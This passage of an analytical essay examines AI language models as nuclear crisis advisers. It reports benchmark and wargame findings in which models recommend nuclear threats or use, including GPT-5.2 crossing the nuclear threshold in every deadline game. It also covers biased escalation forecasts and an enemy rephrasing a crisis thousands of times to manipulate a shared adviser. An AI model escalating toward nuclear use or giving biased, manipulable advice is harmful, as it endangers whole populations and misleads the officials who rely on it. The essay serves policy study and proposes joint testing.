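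The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 10 per cent of answers for the United States, 14 per cent for Britain, 17 per cent for France and 31 per cent for North Korea. Some of this variation may reflect real doctrine, because certain countries do threaten early nuclear use and the models often mentioned national policies. If an analyst asked these models what North Korea would do, they might predict similarly warlike behaviour, though the benchmark did not test predictions. Such a prediction would make an American or South Korean first strike look more necessary.

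The wording mattered less. Adding sentences that described a threat to the nation's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Payne found that it crossed the threshold for nuclear use in all its games with a deadline, but as an adviser in the benchmark it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one answer in 10,000. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a long game gives a model many more opportunities to use nuclear weapons than a single question does. Still, the gap is so wide that how a model acts when playing a leader is a poor guide to what it would advise, at least in a first answer. Neither study tested a real leader taking a model's advice over several days, which is the case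 that matters most for a guarantee.

The benchmark has other limits. It has no correct answers or human expert responses to compare with the models' answers. Its list of options leaves out consulting allies, sending a private message and asking for more information, any of which a good adviser might suggest first. When models were allowed to reject the whole list on a small sample of questions, they did so in 19 per cent of the escalation answers. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells planning software to the Pentagon, but the team has published the questions and answers for others to check.

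The leading American companies have already replaced the models tested in both studies. A new model can behave quite differently from its predecessor, so these scores are no substitute for testing the version a government plans to use.

### Advice to allies about nuclear weapons

The proliferation questions bear most directly on the fear behind American guarantees, that allies will build their own nuclear weapons. The models almost never recommended doing this. They advised a weapons programme in 0.2 per cent of answers for Germany and Japan, 1.2 per cent for South Korea and 1.4 per cent for Ukraine.

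These numbers, which an American official might welcome, partly reflect how the questions were written. Every question included an opinion from local officials, typically an objection that a bomb would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Jensen and colleagues had no version without one for comparison. The questions also didn't describe a guarantor threatening to leave, the situation in which support for nuclear weapons rose among European and South Korean experts.

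A deeper problem is that a model's advice may take American protection for granted. In one published answer, ERNIE advised Japan against building nuclear weapons, partly because the American nuclear umbrella "provides a credible deterrent". The question had not mentioned the United States. A Japanese leader who asked it would probably be doing so because the umbrella no longer seemed credible. Such advice could leave an ally too trusting, or simply annoy a government that had already decided the Americans were unreliable.

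When asked how to stop another country's nuclear programme, the models recommended the strongest kind of intervention, such as a military strike, in 9 per cent of answers for the United States, the guarantor, compared with 3 per cent for South Korea and 2 per cent for Japan. The countries may not all have appeared in the same scenarios, which could account for part of the gap. Even so, two allies could get different advice from the same model about the same reactor because each had given its own name.

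### What makes officers trust a machine

A language model's advice can affect a crisis only if someone acts on it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI system in a large war and rated how much they trusted the system in each one. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's precision, its independence from human control and the number of civilians who died.

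On a scale of 0 to 100, the highest level of civilian deaths reduced the officers' trust in AI by 31 points compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised it by 11 points compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy lowered it by 9 points compared with control shared with a person, and international regulation raised it by about 9 compared with none. The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes, and one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

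The experiment described AI-enabled military technology in general and did not mention language models giving advice, so applying its results to crisis advisers takes some guesswork. On most of these points, an adviser would look trustworthy because it works with information, kills nobody directly, and leaves the final decision to a person. But precision, which raised trust more than any other technical feature, is very hard to establish for an adviser. An army can test whether software recognizes a tank, but there have been too few nuclear crises to show how often a model correctly identifies an enemy's intentions. Officers might then judge the model by how confident and well written its answers are, which is the mistake Erskine and Miller fear.

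In the survey, American officers' trust in the technology did not depend on whether France, Turkey, China or another country had also adopted it. This gives allies little reason to expect that sharing a system would make each side trust it more. International regulation did increase the officers' trust, but American regulation produced almost the same level.

### Different advisers, or the same one

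If Washington and Seoul each asked a model what North Korea was about to do, they could get very different answers, judging by the forecasts in Payne's games. On average, GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponents' actions were 43 points too low on the escalation scale, and Gemini's were 55 points too high. The 98-point difference is about the distance from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The models were forecasting different opponents in different games, so they might disagree less about a single enemy. But if Seoul's model predicted more escalation than Washington's, Seoul would be readier to launch a strike that Washington considered unnecessary. In the reverse case, South Korea could be drawn into an American war that its own model's forecast had indicated was avoidable.

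Such a disagreement can be useful if it makes both governments look at the evidence again, but much less so if each side defends its own software. Officers can ask a model to explain its advice, as they would a human analyst, but the benchmark shows that the model's next answer may recommend something else.

Two allied governments might get different advice even if they used the same model. Suppose it recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers to a certain question. If each government asks once, the chance that only one receives that recommendation is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. Advice could also differ if Japanese and American officials each used the model in their own language. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese than in English.

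Asking the model repeatedly removes much of this randomness. If each government asks five times and follows the majority, the chance of acting on the 20 per cent answer falls to about 6 per cent. But repetition does not correct bias. If the model misjudges the enemy in 80 per cent of its answers, a majority of five will be wrong 94 per cent of the time. Both governments would then probably make the same mistake, as in the voting example.

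An enemy could study a shared adviser too. Anyone can download five of the eight models in the benchmark and run them privately. Before moving troops towards a border, an enemy could describe the move to the model thousands of times in different words and pick the version least likely to produce a forceful recommendation. In the simulation, opponents needed several turns to learn that GPT-5.2 would hold back when there was no deadline. An enemy with a copy of an ally's adviser could learn how it tends to respond before the crisis began. A military version with secret data and different instructions would be harder to imitate, but those changes could also make it behave differently from the models in the published tests.

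The allies could run the same tests. The Nuclear Consultative Group already holds exercises. Before an exercise, both governments could run the same invented crisis through their systems many times, in Korean and English, with and without a deadline. Officials would learn which system tended to predict an attack and how much its advice varied. If the systems gave different advice in a real crisis, officials would have some idea whether the evidence or the software was the cause.
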